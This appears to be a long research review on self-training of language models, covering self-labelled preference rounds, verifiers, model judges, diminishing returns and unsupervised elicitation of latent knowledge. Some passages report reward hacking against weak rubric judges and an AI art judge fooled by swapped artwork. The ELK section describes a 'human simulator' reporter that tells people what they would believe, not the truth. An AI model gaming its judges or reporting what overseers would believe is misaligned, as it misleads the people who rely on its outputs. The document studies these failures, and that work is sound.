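*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attributes fading gains to a shortage of suitable problems. A DPO pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. As the model improves, it gets more problems right every time, but it still produces no right answers to the hardest ones, so neither group can supply pairs. The moderately hard problems, from which the model learns most, run out.

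If each answer is right with probability $q$, the chance that $N$ independent answers include both right and wrong ones is

$$1-q^N-(1-q)^N$$

If the model samples 16 answers to a problem it solves 90% of the time, there is an 81% chance that they include both a correct and an incorrect answer, which are needed to form a pair. The chance drops to 15% for a problem it solves 99% of the time.

The part about unsolved problems applies more to training with an answer key than to Jiao and colleagues' own method. Their method treats the majority answer as correct, so it can form pairs even from problems the model never solves.

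To keep moderately hard problems coming, they gave the model new ones in every round. They had first fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4o's solutions to 500,000 problems, then run one round of DPO with GPT-4o's answers as the key. The model was therefore already DPO-tuned when it began to label its own data, although for correct mathematics rather than human preferences. Each of the five self-labelled rounds used about 160,000 unseen problems. These are the accuracies in per cent:

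| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| GSM8K | 86.6 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| College Math | 35.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

The MATH score rose in every round, though by only 0.4 points, or about 20 of the 5,000 test problems, in each of the last three. The steady rise across rounds is convincing, even though none of those last three gains would be on its own.

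Another model, Mathstral-7B, trained on the same 300,000 problems in every round. Its MATH score rose from 66.7% to 67.8% and then 68.6%, before falling to 68.2%. It also did not benefit from the problem collection that had helped Llama. Jiao and colleagues say Mathstral had already seen that collection in earlier training. Both results fit their explanation, but the two runs used different models and different problems. A proper control would have trained Llama on its first 160,000 problems five times.

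In the self-ranking experiments, too, Meta-Rewarding, which used new prompts in each round, kept improving for longer than DICE, which reused its prompts.

However, Jiao and colleagues couldn't find enough good unseen programming problems, so they mixed new problem sets with the old ones. They started with the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5, which they had fine-tuned on correct programs written by GPT-4o. To create test cases, they had other language models write inputs, ran the model's own programs on them, and treated the most common output as the expected one. Accuracy on the APPS programming benchmark rose from 15.4% to 17.4%, 18.0% and 19.1% over three rounds.

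Only 63% of the test cases generated in the first round were correct, yet they worked slightly better than the real ones, which took the model to 16.9% accuracy. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to quantity, since there were about ten generated tests per problem and five real ones. When they used only five generated tests per problem, accuracy was 14.8%. The share of correct test cases rose to 67% in the second round and then levelled off, which they give as another reason for the plateau. Running a program doesn't show whether its output is right unless the correct answer is already known.

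### A strict check on the finished product

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* used a check that doesn't depend on the model's own evaluations. The task was to write a complete video game project from a one-paragraph brief. Qwen3-14B, apparently the post-trained version, was first fine-tuned on 111 reference projects. In each round, the model wrote eight projects per brief, and a game engine tried to launch them. Up to two that launched without errors were added to the reference projects, and training restarted from the original Qwen3-14B on the enlarged set.

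On 25 tasks from types of game absent from the training data, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after the first round, 30.9% after the second and 42.2% after the third. The second and third rounds each added more than the first. Better training data explains much of this growth, because when a later model wrote the same number of training projects as in round one, the share reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

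The controls show that the strict check mattered. A lenient check that ignored most errors accepted 887 of 888 projects, though only 73 could launch cleanly. Training on the accepted projects left the rate at 8.6%. Adding duplicates of the reference projects instead lowered the rate to 5.6%.

A second experiment measured the value of precision, the share of accepted programs that are actually correct. Qwen3-4B, lightly fine-tuned on APPS, trained on 1,300 of its own programs, and the experimenters replaced some of the correct ones with failures. If $\pi$ is the precision and $\Delta(\pi)$ the resulting gain in accuracy, the results closely follow a straight line:

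$$\Delta(\pi)\approx\pi\,\Delta(1)$$

| Precision | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gain (points) | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Predicted gain (points) | 7.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

On this line, a wrong program in the training data adds roughly nothing to accuracy. Consistent with this, training only on programs that had failed at least one test lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points in a separate run, though it lowered the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 3.2 points. Wrong labels do more harm in DPO.

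The relation may be too optimistic for a model that filters its own work, because the failures in this experiment were ordinary ones, while such a model lets through the errors it rates highly. In Lee and Liang's experiments, training on unfiltered code lowered accuracy, although many of the programs must have been correct.

Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.6 points, while hiding three quarters of the correct programs had almost no effect when the number accepted stayed the same. A strict filter can therefore reject most good answers with little harm, as long as the model writes enough candidates. Generating four times as many candidates added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but an insignificant 0.3 points when the filter accepted partly correct ones.

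This asymmetry didn't appear in reinforcement learning with GRPO, which penalises correct answers that the check rejects, so the model learns to avoid them. With a perfect check, 70% of the model's answers in training were right. The share was 63% when the check wrongly passed a quarter of incorrect answers, and 61% when it wrongly failed a quarter of correct ones.

Even a precise check improves mainly what it measures. An AI judge that took no part in training found that projects that both launched and implemented the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds, so the games did get better. But the share of launched projects that implemented the brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

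### Model judges and human preferences

Most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked with anything like a launch test, so a model usually has to judge it. Such judges are easy to mislead. In the video game benchmark, replacing plain coloured shapes with randomly chosen artwork, without changing the game's code, multiplied the official AI judge's art score by 1.8.

*RLVP* (2026) compares penalties from a fixed rule with penalties from the model's own critiques, on tasks where every attempt fails and outcome rewards therefore give no training signal. The rule-based penalties trained the model successfully in every run, but the critique-based ones had no effect, even though the critiques caught every violation. The paper attributes this to a false-positive rate of about 6%, because a frozen version of the critic failed in the same way. This is surprising, since training worked in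 other experiments with far more label noise. One possible reason is that violations were rare. If 5% of steps break the rule, a critic that also flags 6% of the steps that follow it raises more false alarms than true ones.

A judge can do better if it has learned from real outcomes. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic predicts whether a proposed change to a machine learning system will improve its results. The critic was trained using a teacher that had access to the outcomes of such experiments. Majority votes from the frozen critic, used as the only reward, still gave Qwen-3.5-35B a useful training signal. No new experimental results entered the loop at that point, but the critic retained some information from earlier ones.

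Human preferences can enter the loop in the same way, through a judge that learns from them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses them to train a model that writes a weighted list of criteria for each research question. Another language model scores reports against the list, and GRPO trains on the total score. The preferences need updating when standards change, as Anthropic's did when it stopped favouring evasive refusals.

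Good criteria don't make up for a weak judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when weak judges were used in training, their scores on medical and scientific tasks rose, but scores from a stronger panel of other models did not improve to match. Stronger judges reduced this problem, but answers still became less accurate, concise and relevant as they became more complete. Rubrics that reward including a point are easier to write than rubrics that penalise everything an answer should leave out.

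### Self-judgement in production models

Developers already combine self-judgement with outside checks in production models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), reinforcement learning works extremely well where external tools can verify answers, as in some mathematics and programming. For more general questions, DeepSeek followed the constitutional approach and had DeepSeek-V3 vote on the quality of answers, with written principles as additional input.

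Voting over six judgements instead of relying on one raised the model's score from 87.0% to 89.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The safety score rose from 87.0% to 89.5%. DeepSeek credits self-feedback with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 70.0%, compared with 50.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5, but the two models differed in many other ways, and the report has no comparison that isolates the effect of self-feedback.

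Moonshot AI used a similar combination for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model learned from tasks with verifiable results and from its own critiques, in which it graded its answers against rubrics.

The 2026 successor to DeepSeek-V3 relies heavily on specialised teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained more than ten expert models in different domains, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final model then writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant experts:

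$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This resembles the self-distillation methods in the previous section, but the teacher is a separately trained expert instead of the same model with a hint. DeepSeek also runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once, in which models can execute code and use tools during training and testing.

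For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's training uses a generative reward model, which writes its assessments as text. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, says this reduces the need for human annotation but still requires rubric-guided evaluation data. Kili has a commercial interest in demand for such data, but its description fits the results on rubric-based training, where the quality of both the judge and the criteria limited what the model learned.

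## Do the gains last, and do they reflect new ability?

Gains from self-training usually level off or reverse within a few rounds, even when the data is labeled using an answer key. Most of the improvement seems to come from using existing abilities more reliably. It is harder to show that self-training never adds new abilities, partly because a model tested twice with no training in between can also appear to have learned something.

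### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Pass@k extends pass@1 to several attempts: it is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $q_i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[1-(1-q_i)^k\big]$$

Pass@1 is just the average of the $q_i$. When $k$ is large, pass@k depends mostly on the problems the model rarely solves.

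Suppose a model solves half of its problems 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 40% and pass@8 is 78%. Training then raises the first half to 95% and lowers the second half to 2%. Pass@1 rises to 48.5%, but pass@8 falls to 57%. The trained model is better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who can check eight answers. It is also a worse starting point for another round of training, because it writes fewer correct answers to the hard problems.

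If pass@1 rises and pass@k stays flat, the model has probably become more reliable at what it could already do. A rise in pass@k at large $k$ is better evidence of new ability, though 128 attempts would usually miss a solution the model finds once in 10,000. In the loops run by Song and colleagues and in *SPECTRUM*, pass@1 rose while pass@k fell at large $k$.

### Self-improvement reversal

In an early systematic study, *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) fine-tuned three pretrained models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, on the training answers for each task. In each later iteration, they had the model write 50 answers per problem, sorted these using an answer key, and trained the model on the sorted answers with SFT, DPO or the two in alternation. Accuracy levelled off or slipped after four or five iterations, even though the answer key gave more reliable labels than a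 model's own judgements.

The stronger starting model gained less. With repeated SFT, LLaMA-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K and LLaMA-3-8B from 66.4% to 69.1%. But both were pretrained models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior tuning.

Wu and colleagues then collected the test problems that a later version of Mistral-7B solved but the first fine-tuned version had missed, and gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. Random guessing would also solve nearly all the multiple-choice questions in 64 attempts, because each has only five options, so only the mathematics and programming results are informative. These results suggest that the later versions had become better at producing solutions that the first version could already find.

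Both right and wrong answers also became less varied with each iteration. They contained fewer distinct word sequences and were more alike in meaning, and the mathematical solutions used fewer distinct equations.

To see whether the gains carried over, they trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from the harder MATH benchmark. Repeated SFT and the alternating method lowered accuracy. Repeated DPO raised it, but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest of five levels:

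$$\text{disparity}=\frac{\text{accuracy at level 1}-\text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}$$

Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO improved performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Their disparity measure can't establish this alone, because disparity can increase even when both levels improve, for example, if level 1 rises from 50% to 60% and level 5 from 10% to 11%. Wu and colleagues call the overall pattern self-improvement reversal, in which accuracy rises while variety and performance on unfamiliar problems decline.

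*Better, Faster* reports a sharper loss in a model that was already instruction-tuned. Over three iterations of DPO on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's score on that test stayed near 92%, while its score on medical questions fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%. Some of this drop may come from formatting, because GSM8K answers are numbers, the medical test's answers are letters, and the grading counted any answer it couldn't extract as wrong. With the paper's own method, which filters out repetitive reasoning and collects more solutions to hard problems, the medical score stayed between 53% and 54%.

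### What an untrained model appears to learn

When a model solves a problem it previously failed, the cause may be training or luck. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much luck contributes by giving the same tests to trained copies of Qwen3-8B, apparently the post-trained version, and to a copy that received no further training.

The untrained model answered the same 200 mathematics problems once in each of two tests, always choosing the most likely token. Six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, even though the model had no training between the tests. This method should give identical answers every time, but small numerical differences arise when a server processes many requests together. Sending requests one at a time cut the share of verdicts that changed between tests from 8% to 2%.

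Taking many samples doesn't fully solve the problem. A common test of new ability counts problems that the original model never solved in, say, 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. The problem therefore has a 20% chance of looking newly solved even if the model hasn't changed. When the untrained Qwen3-8B tried again on 25 competition problems it had missed, it solved seven. Requiring two successes instead of one lowered the average false rate to 5.8%, which is still higher than the 4.8% that majority-vote self-training scored.

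Xu and colleagues therefore combined 11 evaluations of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems, and tested whether each problem's success rate had risen significantly. The test found no improvements when they held out an untrained evaluation and treated it as the result of training. They then compared three sources of training answers over three rounds of 256 problems each. The self-trained models wrote their own answers, selected by majority vote or with an answer key, while in the third case a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote them. Where there are three numbers, each is a separate run:

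| Source of training data | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems that improved, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Larger model's answers | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The 22 problems are those the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from the larger model helped on many of them, while self-training helped on almost none. A regression showed that learning from the larger model had a bigger advantage on these problems than its greater overall gain would explain.

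This is good evidence that self-training mostly improved results on problems already within reach, but much weaker evidence about problems that were out of reach. The untrained model never solved ten of the 22 problems. Across three runs, the larger model's answers improved results on five of those ten, while all the self-training runs together improved results on at most two, a difference that could easily be chance. The training was also short and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier studies of reinforcement learning with an answer key reached conflicting conclusions about longer training. A 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues found that untrained models overtake trained ones at large $k$, while another paper that year argued the opposite for prolonged training.

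By contrast, the losses were clear. Of 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, 106 went from mostly solved to mostly unsolved after self-training with the answer key, and 88 did after self-training with majority voting. Without self-training, about eight did. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the answer-key run.

### Model size and distance from the training task

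The Knights and Knaves experiments described earlier show how gains depend on model size. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* used instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, so all of them were tuned before the loop began. Each model judged its own answers several times and trained with DPO on accepted and rejected ones. In a second version, the model also revised rejected answers. Training used puzzles with two or three characters, and the tests had two to eight. These are the accuracies in per cent, taking the best of four settings for the judging threshold in the third column:

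| Parameters | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The middle-sized model gained the most. The smallest model's judgments were too inaccurate for it to benefit. The largest gained 5.3 points, compared with the 6.1 it would have gained from correct labels, so better labels would have added at most 0.8 points in that round.

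Further rounds helped the four-billion-parameter model less. Its accuracy went from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three, again using the best threshold for each round. The other three thresholds left it below 43.3% in the third round, so that last gain may be noise. When the second round used correct labels instead of the model's own verdicts, accuracy reached 53.2%. The model could therefore still learn a lot from these puzzles, but not much more from its own verdicts.

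Accuracy also improved on harder puzzles of the same kind, rising from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round on those with six to eight characters. Gains were smaller when the model was trained with the same method on 20,000 general reasoning prompts and tested on standard benchmarks. Scores rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on a test with tables, but didn't improve on GSM8K. In these experiments, pass@1 rose but pass@32 stayed largely unchanged, which again suggests more reliable use of existing ability.

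Better data can delay the decline. In the five-iteration test described earlier, the method from *Better, Faster* was still improving after two older methods had begun to decline. When a model reached the right answer midway through its reasoning but ended with a wrong one, the method cut the reasoning at the right answer and had the model answer again. This produced more solutions to hard problems, but it required the answer key. In the main three-iteration experiment, the average score over three model sizes and two tests rose by 6.7, 1.5 and 0.7 points in successive iterations of SFT. These models had first trained on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so they did not learn only from their own outputs.

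### Textbook exercises and olympiad problems

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could learn physics from 11 textbooks and apply it to new problems. One test has 88 difficult exercises taken from the books and excluded from the training material. The other has 90 olympiad problems that Qwen3-8B failed in eight attempts but solved with guidance based on the textbooks. Many problems have several parts. The scores below are the percentages of parts that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

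| Method | Qwen3-8B, textbook | Qwen3-8B, olympiad | Llama-3.2-3B, textbook | Llama-3.2-3B, olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4 | 56.4 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| Answer-key reward | 38.8 | 57.0 | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Majority-vote reward | 38.8 | 58.6 | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| Self-certainty reward | 38.2 | 58.2 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| Self-generated problems (R-Zero) | 39.1 | 58.1 | 10.7 | 18.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that gains on textbook exercises rarely transfer to harder problems. Qwen3-8B's scores fit this conclusion, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's show the reverse. Every method in the table raised Llama's olympiad score by at least 3.8 points, but only one raised its textbook score.

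The Qwen3-8B results also have the weakness that *Phantom Gains* describes. The benchmark includes problems because that model failed them, and its starting scores on whole problems appear to come from those same attempts. If retested, the untrained model would probably solve some of them. The best method raised the share of olympiad problems solved in full from zero to 7.0%, but the starting score is zero because of how the problems were selected, so part of the rise may be luck. Llama's scores don't have this weakness, since its failures weren't used to choose the problems.

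A separate experiment, which depends less on the starting score, tracked five loops on Qwen3-8B as they used more computing time. Self-certainty training and R-Zero peaked and then declined. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs generated from the textbooks never clearly beat the starting model. GEPA and ACE, which improve the instructions in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, also levelled off. ACE reached about 40% on the textbook exercises after 8.5 hours on one processor and was still between 38% and 41% after 62.5 hours, averaged over three runs.

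Most of the trained models still needed help with the olympiad problems. With the textbook-based guidance in the prompt, four of the five fully solved about 90% of them, compared with 3–7% without it. A stronger model wrote that guidance with access to the solutions, so the test doesn't show that the trained models could have produced such guidance themselves.

### When does new data stop teaching the model?

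Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a warning sign in the training data. After each round they fit a small language model, $M_{t-1}$, to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token under $M_{t-1}$. They call $C_t$ the learnable information gain. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, and $p_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$, this equals

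$$C_t=D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how much the data changed, and the other two measure the change in its variety. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the new data repeats the old or that an equal loss of variety cancelled out the new material. The measure also doesn't account for correctness, so a round that produced new but nonsensical data would score highly.

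$C_t$ still worked well as a warning. Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds on the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base, and accuracy rose, levelled off and declined with every method. Each time, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule and 47.1% at the best checkpoint of each run.

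In one basic loop, pass@1 rose from 41.6% in round two to 43.0% in round four, then fell to 28.9% by round 15. Pass@8 followed the same pattern, going from 73.8% to 75.4% and then 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem nearly halved after the peak. The model had become less reliable and its solutions less varied. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because this loop checked answers against the correct ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated training on text the model could already produce, which narrows its range of solutions. Adding new questions from outside the loop raised their own method's average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%.

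### What a fair test of fading returns would need

None of these experiments shows that gains fade faster on tuned models, because none put a pretrained model and its tuned version through the same loop for several rounds. The closest one used self-certainty to train both versions of Qwen2.5-3B, but for less than one and a half passes through the problems, and better formatting explained the pretrained model's early gain on MATH500.

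A fair test would apply the same method and prompts to a pretrained model and the tuned model made from it. It would run for at least five rounds, because some declines began only in the third round or later. Half of the runs would reuse their prompts and half would get new ones, to separate the effect of tuning from a shortage of suitable problems. Graders would accept a right answer in any format. The results would also include changes in odds, since the same improvement in odds adds fewer points to a high starting score.

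Each starting model would also need an untrained copy, evaluated on every test as often as the trained ones. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations of the untrained model were too few for a stable estimate of false gains on AIME, but nine were enough. These evaluations take little extra compute, since every run already begins by evaluating the untrained model. A further control would train each model on its own unselected answers, to show how much fine-tuning changes it without any useful signal.

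Every condition would need at least three runs. In one comparison, majority voting lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained in the first run, but 1.53 and 1.33 in the next two. Someone who ran it only once could have concluded that it helped or that it hurt, depending on the run.

Measuring the few-shot gap, the spread in answer quality and the judge's accuracy before each round would show which source of improvement had run out. Outside tests are also needed, because the training signal can improve just before a model fails. In one majority-vote run, Xu and colleagues saw the votes become more accurate and more unanimous just before the model collapsed into repetition. Answer length should be tracked too, because it can distort test results. Models trained on the larger model's answers copied its long style, and in one experiment the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from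 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective method appear to do the most harm.

Tests of self-alignment would also need blind human comparisons, questions outside the training subject and a large test of harmlessness, in addition to an AI judge's preferences. Xu and colleagues first tried ten harmful requests and saw refusals drop by ten percentage points after self-training. With 50 requests the drop disappeared, but that sample could rule out only changes larger than about 11 points. If training changed the verdict on a tenth of a model's answers and caused a net loss of five points, a paired test would need about 310 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level. That is more than five times the 58 harmlessness questions in the trial on Tulu 2 DPO.

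## Can a model draw out knowledge it holds but does not express?

A model can draw out some kinds of knowledge that it holds but does not express. When a pretrained model has to judge whether given answers are right, methods that use no labels can perform nearly as well as training on correct labels. They fail when some other feature of the data is more prominent than truth, and this may not be detectable from the model's own signals. The hope in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* that self-alignment might elicit a tuned model's latent knowledge is still largely untested, because researchers have tried these methods mostly on pretrained models.

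### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system. An AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to forecast that footage correctly.

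Christiano and colleagues would like to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor represents. People can only train it on cases they understand, such as break-ins clumsy enough to be obvious on camera. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

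A direct translator reports what the model knows, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the data equally well. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. This is a worst-case argument, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. But RLHF has the same structure, because it rewards answers that look right to the people rating them.

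### Contrast-consistent search

One way around the problem is to avoid human answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

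For each yes–no question, such as whether cats are mammals, they wrote one text that answers "Yes", $x_i^{+}$, and one that answers "No", $x_i^{-}$. They recorded the activations for both, then subtracted the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the easiest difference to find would be the final word. A probe, which is a very small classifier, then turns the adjusted activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

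$$p(x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b\big)$$

Training changes only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model alone. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^{+})-(1-p(x_i^{-}))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^{+}),\,p(x_i^{-})\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two towards zero.

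Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. These averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. A similar probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS's gain over prompting was about a quarter of that probe's gain.

A second experiment tested for hidden knowledge more directly. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Its accuracy with CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the knowledge was still in the activations.

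The results also suggest that supervised training narrows the gap between the knowledge a model holds and what it outputs. CCS beat prompting by 12.7 points on T5, but by only 1.7 on UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. Neither model had been trained with RLHF or DPO.

CCS wasn't entirely free of labels. It finds two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which one is true, and Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment scored higher against the labels. They also balanced the datasets so that both answers were right about equally often.

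### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many things other than truth satisfy the CCS conditions. Take any yes–no property of the questions, $h(q_i)$, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output $p(x_i^{+})=h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^{-})=1-h(q_i)$. Since $h$ is always 0 or 1, both terms of the loss vanish:

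$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0,\qquad\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The probe has learned to count letters, yet it achieves the lowest possible loss. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that tracks an arbitrary property without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

The theorems don't show that a simple linear probe could express such properties, or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had probes classify film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. They then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.

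In a more realistic version, a character named Alice, introduced as an expert whom everyone copies, gave a random opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This is close to the human simulator, since the probe's output tracks what a person in the text believes. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern, but the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Instruction tuning may have made the review more prominent, though this evidence comes from one model and one kind of distraction.

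"Banana" affects CCS even though it appears in both texts of a pair and CCS looks for differences between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that models seem to represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", and these combinations do differ within a pair. They group similar pairs and subtract the averages within each group. On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy on texts with distracting words from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels.

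Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy can't separate what a model knows from what it takes a character to believe. On three models, they also failed to reproduce Farquhar and colleagues' finding that almost half of the probes learned Alice's opinion when it was only implied. Subtle distractions may therefore be less of a problem than blatant ones.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

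Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a much richer form of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of claims, for example that a particular solution to a mathematics problem is correct. It looks for true-or-false labels that are easy for a pretrained model to predict from one another. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

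$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ on claim $x_i$, given all the other labelled claims as examples in the prompt. This first part is the mutual predictability of the labels. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

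Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and has the model label it with the other labelled claims in the prompt.
3. It repairs any new contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, for example, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. For each clash, ICM tries the permitted combinations of labels and keeps the one with the highest score.
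4. It keeps the new labels if the score went up. If the score fell by $\delta$, it keeps them with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls during the search. Early on, ICM can accept a setback to escape a bad start, and later it becomes strict.
5. When it has labelled the whole set, the pretrained model trains on the labels or uses them as few-shot examples.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings are possible. Mutual predictability is lower for the two mixed labellings, such as the one that marks honesty and cheating as more harmless. The other two, which favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating, are equally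 consistent, and only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the right one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects ICM with a measure in which the model predicts each label from the earlier ones only. By the rules of probability, those predictions combine into the probability of the whole set:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_n\mid x_n,\,y_{<n})=\log P_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

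where the right-hand side takes the claims as given. The most coherent labelling is then the one the model finds most likely overall. This resembles sharpening, applied to a whole dataset and not to a single answer, and it has the same weakness: the most likely labelling can be wrong.

### Results against human labels and tuned models

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task and Llama 3.1 70B for the others. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA the model judged whether a given answer was correct. On Alpaca it judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, and on a set of blog posts it judged which of two was by a man. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, after fine-tuning on labels from different sources:

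| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
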